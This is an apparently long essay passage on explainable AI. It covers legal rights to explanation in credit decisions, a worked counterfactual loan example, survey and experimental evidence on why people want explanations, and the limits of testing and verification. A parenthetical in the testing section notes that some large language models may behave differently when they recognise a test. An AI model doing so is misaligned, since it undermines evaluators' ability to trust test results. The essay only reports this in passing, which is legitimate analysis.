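Someone who receives a true explanation may still not know whether the decision was acceptable. If a bank tells an applicant, "Living in your district lowered your score by six points," it has explained what caused the output. To justify the decision, the bank would also have to show why it is acceptable to count her district at all.

Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that the law should mainly require justifications. People expect a judge to set out the facts and the law and give an argument that connects them. A Polish judge who relies on an expert witness can't simply write that the expert decided the matter. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit agency's score should have to meet the same standard.

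But a justification is of little use if it has nothing to do with the cause of the decision. The lender in Norvig's example could refuse a man because of his skin colour and then give his lack of collateral as a valid justification. The applicant therefore needs both an explanation of the real grounds for the refusal and a justification of those grounds.

People often move from understanding a rule to judging whether it is fair without noticing, and Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that they usually rely on intuition to do so. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because she missed three payments last year, she can see why that might matter and judge whether the refusal was fair. If the bank tells her instead that people who type their names in capital letters default more often, she can understand the rule but can't see why it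 should matter, so she can't tell whether it is fair. Selbst and Barocas call a model *inscrutable* if people can't get a sensible description of its rules, and *nonintuitive* if they can't see why the rules are what they are. Most explanation methods deal only with inscrutability. Better descriptions won't make models intuitive, because companies often value machine learning for finding patterns that nobody would have guessed.

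Even if capital letters do predict default, the reason might be that people with poor eyesight use them and also earn less on average, in which case the bank would be penalising a disability. Selbst and Barocas argue that to judge a rule like this, people need an explanation of how the developers made the model as well as of the model itself. This could include what the developers chose to predict, which data they used and what alternatives they rejected. Vredenburgh similarly discusses employers who check applicants' credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness. She doubts that the scores are a good sign of it, but an applicant who learns only that her score counted against her won't know what the employer took it to show, or therefore what to dispute.

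### A refused loan, with numbers

In 2018 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed giving people *counterfactual explanations*, which describe a change to the inputs that would have produced a different output. A bank can produce these explanations even for a model that nobody understands, because it only has to run the model on altered inputs.

Suppose that a bank uses this formula, with income and debt in thousands of pounds:

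score = 0.5 × income − debt + 2 × years in current job − 6 if the applicant lives in the Northside district

The bank lends to anyone who scores 13 or more. An applicant earns £30,000, owes £8,000, has been in her job for three years and lives in Northside. Her score is 15 − 8 + 6 − 6 = 7, so the bank refuses her.

She is six points short, and any one of four changes would make up the difference. To find the smallest, the bank needs to compare pounds with years, which it can do by dividing each change by the typical spread of that input among applicants. In this example, the spreads are £15,000 for income, £4,000 for debt and two years for time in a job.

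| Change | From | To | Change ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £30,000 | £42,000 | 0.8 |
| Debt | £8,000 | £2,000 | 1.5 |
| Years in job | 3 | 6 | 1.5 |
| District | Northside | elsewhere | depends how the bank counts a move |

A bank tells a rejected loan applicant, "If your income had been £42,000, we would have given you the loan." This explanation is short and true, gives her an income to aim for, and keeps the bank's lending formula secret.

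It could also waste her time. The counterfactual holds everything else fixed, but the easiest way for her to earn £42,000 may be to change jobs, which would reset her years in the job to zero. Her new score would then be 21 − 8 + 0 − 6 = 7, the same as before.

The explanation also doesn't mention Northside, although she would have got the loan if she had lived elsewhere. The bank could defend the omission by saying that advice to move house isn't practical. But Górski distinguishes explanations that help someone qualify next time from those that help her complain, and the two can be quite different. A 55-year-old who learns that he would have got a loan at 50 can't use this to qualify, but it is evidence of age discrimination. A bank that gives only practical advice will tend to leave out the things people can't change, which are often what they have most reason to object to.

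The counterfactual also doesn't justify the bank's rules. The applicant still doesn't know why the bank deducts points for Northside, or why it requires a score of 13 instead of 7.

### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 also entitle them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the introductory text, so scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR created a right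 to an explanation.

The word "solely" was another difficulty, and *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) uses it to illustrate the limits of these rules. If an agency calculates a score and a bank employee then makes the decision, the bank could say a person decided. According to Górski, the EU's highest court narrowed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that the rules cover a score if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

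The main authority on explanation is now the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell her about the logic involved. Dun & Bradstreet had told her only that it gave "equal weighting" to certain facts about her, and it argued that trade secrecy protected it from having to say more. It lost in court in 2019 but disclosed nothing further, and the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling. CK sued again. The Vienna court noticed that the information she had received implied that her credit was very good, and it asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

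On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that CK has "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her personal data it used and how. An expert for the Vienna court had thought she needed the mathematical formula, among other things. The Court of Justice said that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that in a case like this it might be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

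The Court also ruled that a company can't refuse simply by claiming a trade secret. It must show the allegedly secret information to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the company's interests against the individual's. An Austrian law that generally ruled out access in such cases was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

The judgment comes close to the entitlement account. The Court reasoned that people can't properly use their right to contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it, and it didn't suggest that a more accurate score would have excused the company from explaining. But it required the company to explain only how it reached the result, not to show that the rule was fair, so CK could receive the full explanation and still lack a justification.

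Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that an organisation bases on an AI system's output, even if a human helps make them. The right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment. A person can invoke it if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

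It is unclear when people can start to rely on Article 86. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. These will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety law. The amendments neither changed nor postponed Article 86, so a lawyer could argue that it has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. Another could reply that it has little effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply in December 2027. Systems already in use by then will mostly be exempt from the Act unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

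Article 86 may never apply to loans, because it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski argues that the Consumer Credit Directive provides that right. The directive requires member states to let consumers obtain a clear explanation of any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing, including its logic and risks.

In the United States, lenders must send people they turn down an *adverse-action notice* that gives the "principal reasons". Unlike the GDPR's rules, this duty covers every adverse credit decision, whether or not a computer made it. A typical reason might be "insufficient income", with no figure for how much income would be enough.

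The principal reasons can also differ from the nearest counterfactual, even when both describe the same formula correctly. Suppose the bank compares the Northside applicant with its average successful one, who earns £36,000, owes £5,000, has spent six years in the same job and lives elsewhere. Compared with him, she loses three points on income, three on debt, six on time in the job and six on her district. The principal reasons for her refusal are therefore her short time in the job and where she lives, though the nearest counterfactual changed only her income.

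### Who chooses the explanation

With so many true explanations available, a bank can choose the one that suits it. Raidl, Bordt and colleagues (2022) base an objection on this in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a summary of their conference paper. They distinguish cooperative situations from adversarial ones. Cancer detection is cooperative, because the programmer, doctor and patient all want the detector to work and to give plausible reasons. A loan decision is adversarial. The bank and the borrower want different things, and the bank has little interest in giving explanations that cast doubt on its own model.

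It also has plenty of freedom, because explanations depend on the training data, the exact shape of the model and the explanation method, all of which the developers choose. In the Northside example, the bank could measure spread only among applicants from that district. If that spread were £8,000 for both income and debt, the change in income would count as 1.5 and the change in debt as 0.75. The bank would then tell her to reduce her debt, again truthfully. Raidl and colleagues argue that outsiders can at best test whether an explanation is consistent with the prediction. All four changes in the table would pass that test, so it wouldn't reveal that the bank had avoided mentioning the district. Raidl and colleagues fear that such explanations could make decisions impossible to contest, which would defeat their purpose on the entitlement account.

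*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes a possible remedy, which is to attach to each explanation a plain statement of its limits. This would help if the bank were honest, but a dishonest bank would write a misleading card too. The Court of Justice offers a better safeguard by requiring a company that claims secrecy to open its records to a court or authority, which can compare the explanation with the real procedure. In CK's case, the Court said that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain any difference between the favourable result it had reported to her and the profile that led to the refusal.

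The bank could also use an interpretable model and publish it. The applicant, or a free adviser, could then work out every row of the table and see the deduction for Northside. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, prefer interpretable models to post-hoc explanations, which they call "fool's gold", but accept that an interpretable model may sometimes be less accurate. The objection is therefore a strong argument against letting banks explain opaque models however they like, but it doesn't show that banks owe borrowers nothing. If banks do owe reasons, the objection supports using models whose reasons other people can check.

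### Whether an appeal would protect people better

Someone who needs a loan may not care much about reasons if a competent person will look at her application again. A reviewer can read a payslip the model never saw, and can correct an error the applicant would not have understood. She may not need an explanation to find wrong data either, since the GDPR gives her a separate right to see the data the company holds about her. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who describes the GDPR's safeguards as "a right to an opportunity to be heard". In philosophy, *No right to an explanation* goes further and argues that in most cases people have no right to most kinds of explanation.

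Vredenburgh replies that explanations and appeals depend on each other, because people need to know the reasons for a decision to tell whether to appeal, and they can't use an explanation to overturn the decision if there is no appeal. She describes Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder who applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013. All the applications included personality tests, and every employer rejected him. He learned from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint, but he was a retired lawyer, and most people who score "red" don't have a lawyer in the family.

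Reviewers also need reasons, because an appeal is of little use if the official hearing it can only repeat a system's score. Górski cites Dutch cases in which officials handling childcare benefits relied on opaque risk scores and treated families in a discriminatory way because the "computer said so".

An institution could avoid part of this problem by having someone independent review every refusal, so that people wouldn't need to know when to appeal. American employment law does something similar for groups. If an employer hires 50 of every 100 men who apply but only 30 of every 100 women, the women's rate is 60% of the men's. Regulators treat anything below 80% as a warning sign, and the employer then has to justify its method. Checks like these could correct more mistakes than explanations do, especially for people who would never complain. How many they correct depends on how often reviewers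 overrule the computer's bad decisions.

The Northside applicant would still benefit from knowing the reasons, because none of her data are wrong. A reviewer who applied the bank's rule correctly would refuse her again, and she wouldn't know how to qualify next time or that the bank had deducted six points for where she lives.

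## What surveys and experiments show about why people want explanations

The four accounts lead to different predictions about how people would respond to excellent evidence that an AI system worked. On the distrust account, they would mostly stop asking for explanations. On the entitlement account, a borrower who was refused a loan would keep asking, because she wants reasons however good the bank's model is. On the discovery account, interest would grow with the model's skill, at least among people who hope to learn from it. On the fault-finding account, demand would depend on what the evidence covered, but people who see explanations would catch errors they would otherwise miss.

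### Asking the public at different levels of accuracy

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to testing the distrust account directly. It reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In one study, 261 Americans rated how important it was for AI to be explainable in five uses: allocating vaccines, sending help after a hurricane, reviewing insurance claims, hiring, and giving seats to standby passengers. The scale ran from 1 ("not at all important") to 5 ("extremely important"), and participants rated each use at four levels of model accuracy: 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%.

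People rated explanations as slightly less important when the model was more accurate. The drop was statistically significant, but the average rating never fell below 3.72, well above "moderately important". Each person rated all four models, so the difference in accuracy was hard to miss, which should, if anything, have exaggerated its effect.

A defender of the distrust account could say that 90% accuracy isn't excellent, since the model still gets one case in ten wrong. A bare percentage also isn't validation, because people aren't told who measured it or on which cases. It is unclear, too, what accuracy means when an AI decides who gets a vaccine, and someone who doubts that there is a single right answer won't find a higher percentage very reassuring. In the study, demand for explanations hardly responded to a stated figure, but it might respond more to a good trial or years of good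 service. However, Nussberger and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people avoided a joke-recommending AI that seemed opaque, even though they knew it was more accurate than people.

The other studies examined what makes explanations matter more. When 170 people rated how much explanations mattered in 20 real applications, parole decisions had the highest median rating, 5, and organising photographs the lowest, 2. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that made decisions and AI that only made recommendations, although the GDPR treats the two very differently. In representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons, ratings were about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes applications than for low-stakes ones, and about 0.6 higher when the AI allocated something scarce. Most applications that allocated something scarce were also high-stakes, so the researchers varied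 stakes and scarcity separately in an experiment with 84 people. High stakes still raised ratings by 0.85 points, and scarcity by 0.49.

The effect of stakes fits almost any account, because people with more to lose have more reason to want assurance and a stronger claim to an explanation. The effect of scarcity is more informative. When there isn't enough vaccine, giving a dose to one person means refusing it to another, and Nussberger and colleagues connect the higher ratings under scarcity with a wish to check that the allocation is fair. That sounds more like entitlement than distrust, although mistakes also do more harm when there is no spare dose to correct them.

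The researchers then had people use a slider to choose between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse. Participants preferred accuracy on average, both in a study of 112 people and in another of 1,344. This preference was stronger when stakes were high, but in the larger study the effect was tiny. So people seem most willing to give up explanations when stakes are high, which is also when they value them most.

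This doesn't show that they want explanations only as a means to accuracy. A patient might give up a private room to get a better surgeon and still want the room for its own sake. The slider also made the choice rather easy, since an AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless. Nussberger and colleagues concede that defining accuracy in terms of mistakes may have made people value it more.

### Two citizens' juries

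Ratings reveal little about people's reasons. For these it helps to look at van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, who studied two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry. Each jury had 18 members, chosen to resemble the English population, who spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing four uses of AI. The uses were diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and a criminal-justice decision that turned on the risk of reoffending. For each, the jurors voted for one of three systems:

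| System | Stroke | Kidney | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation, less accurate than human experts | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| Almost no explanation, more accurate than experts | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In the medical cases, the jurors behaved much as the distrust account predicts. Asked separately how important it was for a patient to receive an explanation, 25 of the 36 answered "not very" or "not at all" for strokes, and 23 did for kidneys. "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won," one group wrote. (They seem to have been thinking of the patient who gets the kidney.)

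In the criminal-justice case, 26 of the 36 participants thought an explanation was very or fairly important. Some said offenders could use the explanation to change their behaviour, and others said people could use it to challenge decisions based on biased data. For recruitment, participants thought rejected applicants needed feedback to do better next time. These reasons are close to the ones Vredenburgh gives for a right to explanation.

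The jurors' comments suggest two reasons for the difference. In the medical cases there was a fact for the system to get right, whereas the jurors doubted that there was always one best person for a job. A rejected applicant can also act on an explanation, but they thought a stroke patient mostly needs the right treatment. High stakes can't account for the difference, since a failed transplant is at least as serious as a lost job.

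The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the witnesses differed. In the medical cases they included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity, who could speak for the people affected. In the other cases they were recruitment staff and criminal-justice experts, and no rejected applicant or offender spoke.

Patients in an interview study, *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Care*, also disagreed with one another. Some wanted a brief account of how an AI system reaches its decisions. Others were content to rely on their doctors' judgement and on regulatory standards, as Babic thinks people do with medicines.

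### People who work with models

Inside organisations, the people who use explanations are mostly the ones who build the models. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists who didn't yet use explanation methods, and most of them were struggling to work out why a model performed badly. The others said that most explanations in their organisations went to machine-learning engineers, who wanted to check what a model had learned before releasing it. Of eight uses the study lists, five served engineers, three served professionals such as loan officers, and none served the people affected by the decisions.

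This is good evidence for the fault-finding account. These engineers can already run the model as often as they like, which Shen thinks is enough for trust. They still want to look inside it because they have to repair the model as well as decide whether to trust it.

The interviews are much weaker evidence about what borrowers and patients want, because organisations had their own reasons for withholding explanations. Some explanations could expose private data, and others could reveal that the model had learned a spurious correlation. Motives also varied within companies. One firm needed explanations to answer customers' complaints, and banks needed them for internal audits required by regulators. Some executives promoted explainability to satisfy their company's AI principles, and Bhatt and colleagues found that it sometimes became a formality.

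Many organisations also judged explanations by how well they matched experts' intuitions. This check will catch some absurd rules, but it could also lead a team to reject a true one, such as Hosu's harmless-looking cancer marker.

Clinicians gave a different mix of reasons. For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. They asked the six who worked in intensive care to imagine an alarm warning of an imminent cardiac arrest that they had not suspected. The four from the emergency department imagined a patient who looked well but whom a model ranked as high-risk.

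The clinicians saw explanations as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues, as MYCIN's developers had suggested physicians would. They wanted to know which readings had set off the alarm so they could compare the model's reasoning with their own and notice if the model lacked part of the patient's history. Most said that a model's overall accuracy was not enough. One senior emergency clinician said that if the model disagreed with the hospital's protocol and nobody knew why, "we are going to be nervous".

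The interviews support the distrust account on one point. All ten clinicians said they would judge a tool by whether it kept being right about their own patients, which is a slow, informal test of reliability. The ten were a convenience sample who already knew about such tools, so their answers may not be typical.

In a survey of 170 physicians cited by van der Veer and colleagues, 88% preferred explainable AI, but the survey didn't measure how much accuracy they would give up for it. Van der Veer and colleagues suggest that physicians care more about explanations than the jurors did because physicians may have to answer for the decision, whereas patients are used to relying on someone else's judgement.

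What clinicians ask for in an interview may also differ from what they use on a busy shift. The evidence here is an anecdote from a reader of Jessica's blog post, who had written a thesis on acute-care clinicians and decision software. The reader had not met a clinician who found SHAP values useful under time pressure, and said staff tend to stop using such features after a month or two.

### Thinking one understands the doctor

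The double standard that worried Zerilli and colleagues depends on people overestimating how well they understand human decisions. In experiments with 2,699 participants, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found that people do overestimate this (*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, 2021).

Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020) describes an experiment in which participants rated how well they understood how a dermatologist or an algorithm examines skin scans for cancer. They then explained the process in writing and rated their understanding again. Ratings for the dermatologist fell because participants discovered that they knew less than they had thought, but ratings for the algorithm did not fall significantly.

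The researchers then showed some participants a diagram of how a doctor or an algorithm judges a mole by its asymmetry, border, colour and diameter. A poster by Cadario (2020) gives average ratings on a seven-point scale:

| | Doctor | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding, without the diagram | 5.31 | 4.20 |
| Understanding, with the diagram | 5.79 | 5.71 |
| Willingness to use, without the diagram | 5.18 | 4.61 |
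| Willingness to use, with the diagram | 5.32 | 5.31 |

The diagram removed almost all of the difference between doctor and algorithm. Explanations like this also worked outside the laboratory, in a further study of 14,013 people that used Google advertisements for a skin-cancer app.

These results support one part of the distrust account, that people approach machines with habits they learned from dealing with human experts. They fit less well with the claim that people really want evidence that the system works. The diagram described a method of diagnosis that a bad algorithm could follow as easily as a good one, yet it made people more willing to use the algorithm. A company with a poor app could presumably attract customers with a similar diagram.

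### More trust and better-founded trust

The company benefits whenever patients trust its app more, but a patient benefits only if she relies on the app more when it is right and less when it is wrong.

The two are easy to confuse because more trust can improve results by itself. Suppose that a model gives advice on 100 cases, and that a doctor who rejects wrong advice always finds the right answer. The table compares an explanation that merely persuades her with one that helps her tell good advice from bad:

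| | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Correct decisions if the model is right in 80 cases | Correct decisions if it is right in 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 70% | 62 | 46 |
| Persuasive explanation | 90% | 90% | 74 | 42 |
| Informative explanation | 90% | 30% | 86 | 78 |

With the good model, the persuasive explanation raises the number of correct decisions from 62 to 74, so a researcher who tested only that model might conclude that the explanation had improved the doctor's judgement. With the bad model, the same explanation makes her decisions worse, and only the informative explanation helps with both models.

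Much of the research can show that people's trust in AI has risen, but not whether it rose in the right cases. The meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) selected 90 studies from 1,305. Sixty of them measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, which have this limitation, and the rest used methods such as interviews and observation.

Explanations don't always increase trust either. Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*, showed 750 healthy people in Britain a video of a chatbot that asked about symptoms and then diagnosed either migraine or temporal arteritis, a much rarer disease. The chatbot then gave no explanation, named the symptoms behind the diagnosis, claimed that 8,217 people with the same symptoms had received the same diagnosis, or described a symptom whose absence would have changed the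 diagnosis.

The type of explanation made no significant difference to trust for either disease (p = 0.65 for migraine and 0.09 for temporal arteritis). Woodcock and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it matters when people know little about the disease, but a p-value of 0.09 doesn't support that conclusion. The study doesn't show that explanations have no effect, either. The researchers had aimed for 200 people per group to detect a small effect, but each group had fewer than 100 once they analysed the diseases separately. The participants also weren't ill, so they had little reason to care whether the chatbot was right.

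Other results are mixed. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of interface design, written explanations did not significantly increase how accurate people thought the AI was (p = 0.272). The study suggests that people may find a system reliable because its suggestions are reasonably accurate, even if they don't understand it. The distrust account would predict this. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 118 people, none of them medical experts, trusted counterfactual explanations more than two kinds of feature attribution.

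### Catching a model's mistakes

If explanations made trust better founded, people who saw them would be better at rejecting bad advice. Mostly they aren't.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether seeing how a model works helps people use it. They gave 3,800 people predictions from models that behaved identically, but let only some of them see how the model worked. Those who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at working out what it would predict, but no better at following it when that would have helped them. People who could see inside the model were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think these people had too much information to deal with.

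This is a problem for Rudin's side as well as for defenders of post-hoc explanations, because the clear models were interpretable and the information about them was true. Rudin could reply that interpretable models mainly help earlier, when their developers find the errors.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only when the AI alone was more accurate than either the person or the two together. In those studies, anything that made people defer to the AI would have looked helpful. Bansal's team therefore used an AI about as accurate as the participants, on three datasets. People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations did not improve their performance further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was correct, like the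 persuasive explanation in the table.

The best-known test of explanations in medicine is a randomised study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in JAMA in 2023. The Hospitalist reports that 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states each judged whether nine patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. A model gave its own rating, and 226 of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heat map of the chest X-ray.

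Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the University of Michigan's account of the study, that clinicians were right about 73% of the time without help. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations didn't restore it, even when the heat map clearly highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density.

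Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Someone who sees a highlighted bone has to realise that the model is using the bone to estimate age, and that it shouldn't. Rudin found this weakness in heat maps, and the participants in Adebayo's study of planted faults had similar trouble.

Several other medical studies found little benefit from explanations. In one from the imaging review, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. An AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heat maps raised it only to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. Only eight of the studies in that review had a low risk of bias. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, explanations didn't make doctors significantly more likely to follow the AI than its suggestion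 alone did. Some doctors thought the factors in the explanation were medically implausible. The same paper cites a study of a psychiatric prescribing tool in which explanations failed to protect users from deliberately bad recommendations.

*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, however, found that when an AI and people with no medical training had both misjudged a radiology report, seeing the AI's explanation for its wrong answer moved people towards the right one. Perhaps the explanation made them reconsider their judgement. If so, explanations might work best on people who have already settled on an answer and have time to rethink it.

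These results are compatible with the fault-finding account, but only in a narrower form. The clinicians in Jabbour's study saw only nine patients, and a rule about people over 80 is hard to recognise in so few. An engineer can run the model on thousands of patients, sort the results by age, and then change the ages to see how the results change. The researchers who found the horse tag and the X-ray shortcuts worked this way. We have much less reason to expect a doctor to find such a fault while treating one patient, and a hospital that relies on her to do so may be less safe than it seems.

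### How the predictions fare

On the present evidence, a higher accuracy figure would reduce the public's demand for explanations only slightly. The distrust account fits the findings better in medicine, where the jurors mostly chose accuracy over explanations. The entitlement account fits better in jobs and criminal justice, and also fits the effect of scarcity. But the views of jurors and survey participants can't settle what people are owed, since a majority can be wrong about that.

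None of these studies properly tested the discovery account, which predicts that people want more explanation from better models. Nussberger's participants wanted slightly less, but they had nothing to learn from a model that assigns standby seats. A fair test would involve people like the eye doctors who wondered how a network could tell men's retinas from women's.

What people say they want is also weak evidence of why they want it. Respondents can call explanations "extremely important" on a questionnaire without giving anything up. The jurors did give reasons, but Norvig's complaint about human explanations applies to those reasons too, because people may ask for an explanation first and think of a reason later, when someone asks why. Cadario's participants were mistaken even about how well they understood their doctors.

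### An experiment that would settle more

Researchers could learn more by varying evidence of reliability and the presence of an explanation independently. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* comes close to this design. It compared AI advice accompanied by performance figures with AI advice accompanied by explanations, and with the Centor score, a simple checklist that doctors already use. Participants felt that they understood the system less with performance figures (4.68) than with the checklist (5.20), but there was no significant difference between the figures and the explanations. The study didn't test the figures and explanations together. All the advice was also correct, so the study can't show whether either would help people reject bad advice.

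In a better experiment, doctors would judge a series of cases with a model's advice. Half would learn only that a company had developed the model. The other half would see the results of an independent trial at hospitals like their own, with separate error rates for different kinds of patient. All of them would estimate how often the model is right, to check whether the second group believed the trial results enough to be reassured by them.

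Each doctor could then ask for an explanation by giving up something small, such as a minute of her time or part of her fee. A computer would decide at random whether she got one, and asking would raise her chance from a quarter to three quarters. Her choice would matter, but the researchers could still compare doctors who asked for an explanation and got one with doctors who asked and didn't. They would need about 385 doctors in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in requests from 60% to 50%.

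Some of the advice should be wrong, and some of the errors should come from a shortcut that worked at the trial hospitals but fails on these cases. Researchers could run versions of the experiment with people whom a model had refused something, such as a payment, and with scientists studying models of different skill. The accounts would then make clearly different predictions:

| Account | Prediction |
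|---|---|
| Distrust | People who believe the trial almost stop asking, and explanations hardly improve their decisions. |
| Fault-finding | Doctors who see explanations reject more of the advice that comes from the shortcut. |
| Discovery | Scientists ask more often as the model's skill rises. |
| Entitlement | People who have been refused go on asking even if they believe the trial. |

Scoring the doctors' reliance on the model is harder. The usual method counts a mistake whenever someone accepts advice that turns out to be wrong. Jessica objects that this can penalise sensible decisions. If a model is right 90% of the time, a doctor alone is right 70% of the time, and the doctor has no way to tell the model's good advice from its bad, she should accept all of it. She will be wrong in 10% of cases, but she couldn't have done better.

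The researchers could instead compare each doctor with an ideal user who has the same information. Suppose real doctors score 90% with or without explanations. If an ideal user would also score 90% either way, the explanations contain nothing useful. If the explanations would raise an ideal user's score to 97%, they contain information the doctors didn't use, and better training or a clearer display might help.

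## How far testing and formal verification can take the place of explanation

The doctors in that experiment would have to judge how much an independent trial should reassure them. The distrust and fault-finding accounts differ on this question, and the answer depends on what testing and mathematical proof can rule out.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a hospital tests a model on n patients and it makes no serious error. If the model's true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, because the model has to get every patient right. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians usually set this probability to 5%:

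(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

According to the *rule of three*, if a system's true failure rate were above 3/n, it would handle n patients without a failure less than one time in twenty. After 10,000 patients without a failure, a hospital can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.03%. To show that it is below one in a million, the hospital would need about 3 million patients without a failure, which would take 82 years at 100 patients a day.

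The bound is also much weaker for small groups. If 300 of the 10,000 patients were pregnant, the clean record shows only that the failure rate for pregnant patients is probably below 1%.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. Some hospital models recalculate each patient's risk every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. At that rate, 10,000 scores could come from 35 patients who each stayed three days, which is closer to 35 independent trials than to 10,000.

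It also assumes that use resembles testing, which is often false. Suppose a model always fails on patients with a certain blood disorder, and one patient in 10,000 at the test hospital has it. There is a 37% chance that a test on 10,000 patients will include none of them, in which case the model passes. A specialist hospital where one patient in 20 has the disorder then buys the model, and it fails on 5% of patients, more than 150 times the bound. A longer test at the first hospital would probably have found a failure, but it would still have put the rate at about 0.01%, which is correct for that hospital. A model that relies on a shortcut can pass for the same reason. (Some large language models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which would break the assumption even if the cases were identical.)

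### Searching for the worst case

Engineers can find rare failures faster through *adversarial testing*, in which a program searches for inputs on which the model does badly instead of drawing cases at random. In the interview *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Kohli, who led DeepMind's work on safe and robust AI, compares this to an exam in which each question depends on the candidate's last answer. An examiner who chooses questions this way will find a weakness sooner than one who has to write them all in advance.

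With an image classifier, the program usually starts from a picture that the model gets right. It works out which tiny changes to the pixels would push the output furthest towards a wrong answer, makes them, and repeats. Kohli mentions a school bus that a network calls an ostrich after a slight change. In *Robust ML*, a set of slides by the computer scientist Aleksander Mądry, adding faint noise to a picture changes its label from "airplane", at 91% confidence, to "radiator", at 99%. The noise is chosen to cause the error, and random testing would almost never produce it.

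One such picture proves that the model can fail, but not how often it will fail in use, since that noise may never occur outside a laboratory. A search that finds no such picture is harder to interpret, because a better search might have found one.

The program also needs a definition of failure. Failure is easy to define for the school bus, because anyone can see that it is still a bus. But if a small fall in blood pressure turns off a hospital alert, someone has to decide whether the alert should have turned off.

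### Proving something about every input

Formal verification replaces the search with a proof. Even a small image network has too many possible inputs to check one by one. Kohli says doing so would take all the computation in the universe. Verification programs work with whole ranges of inputs instead. Kohli compares this to describing a room by its four walls, floor and ceiling, which enclose infinitely many points.

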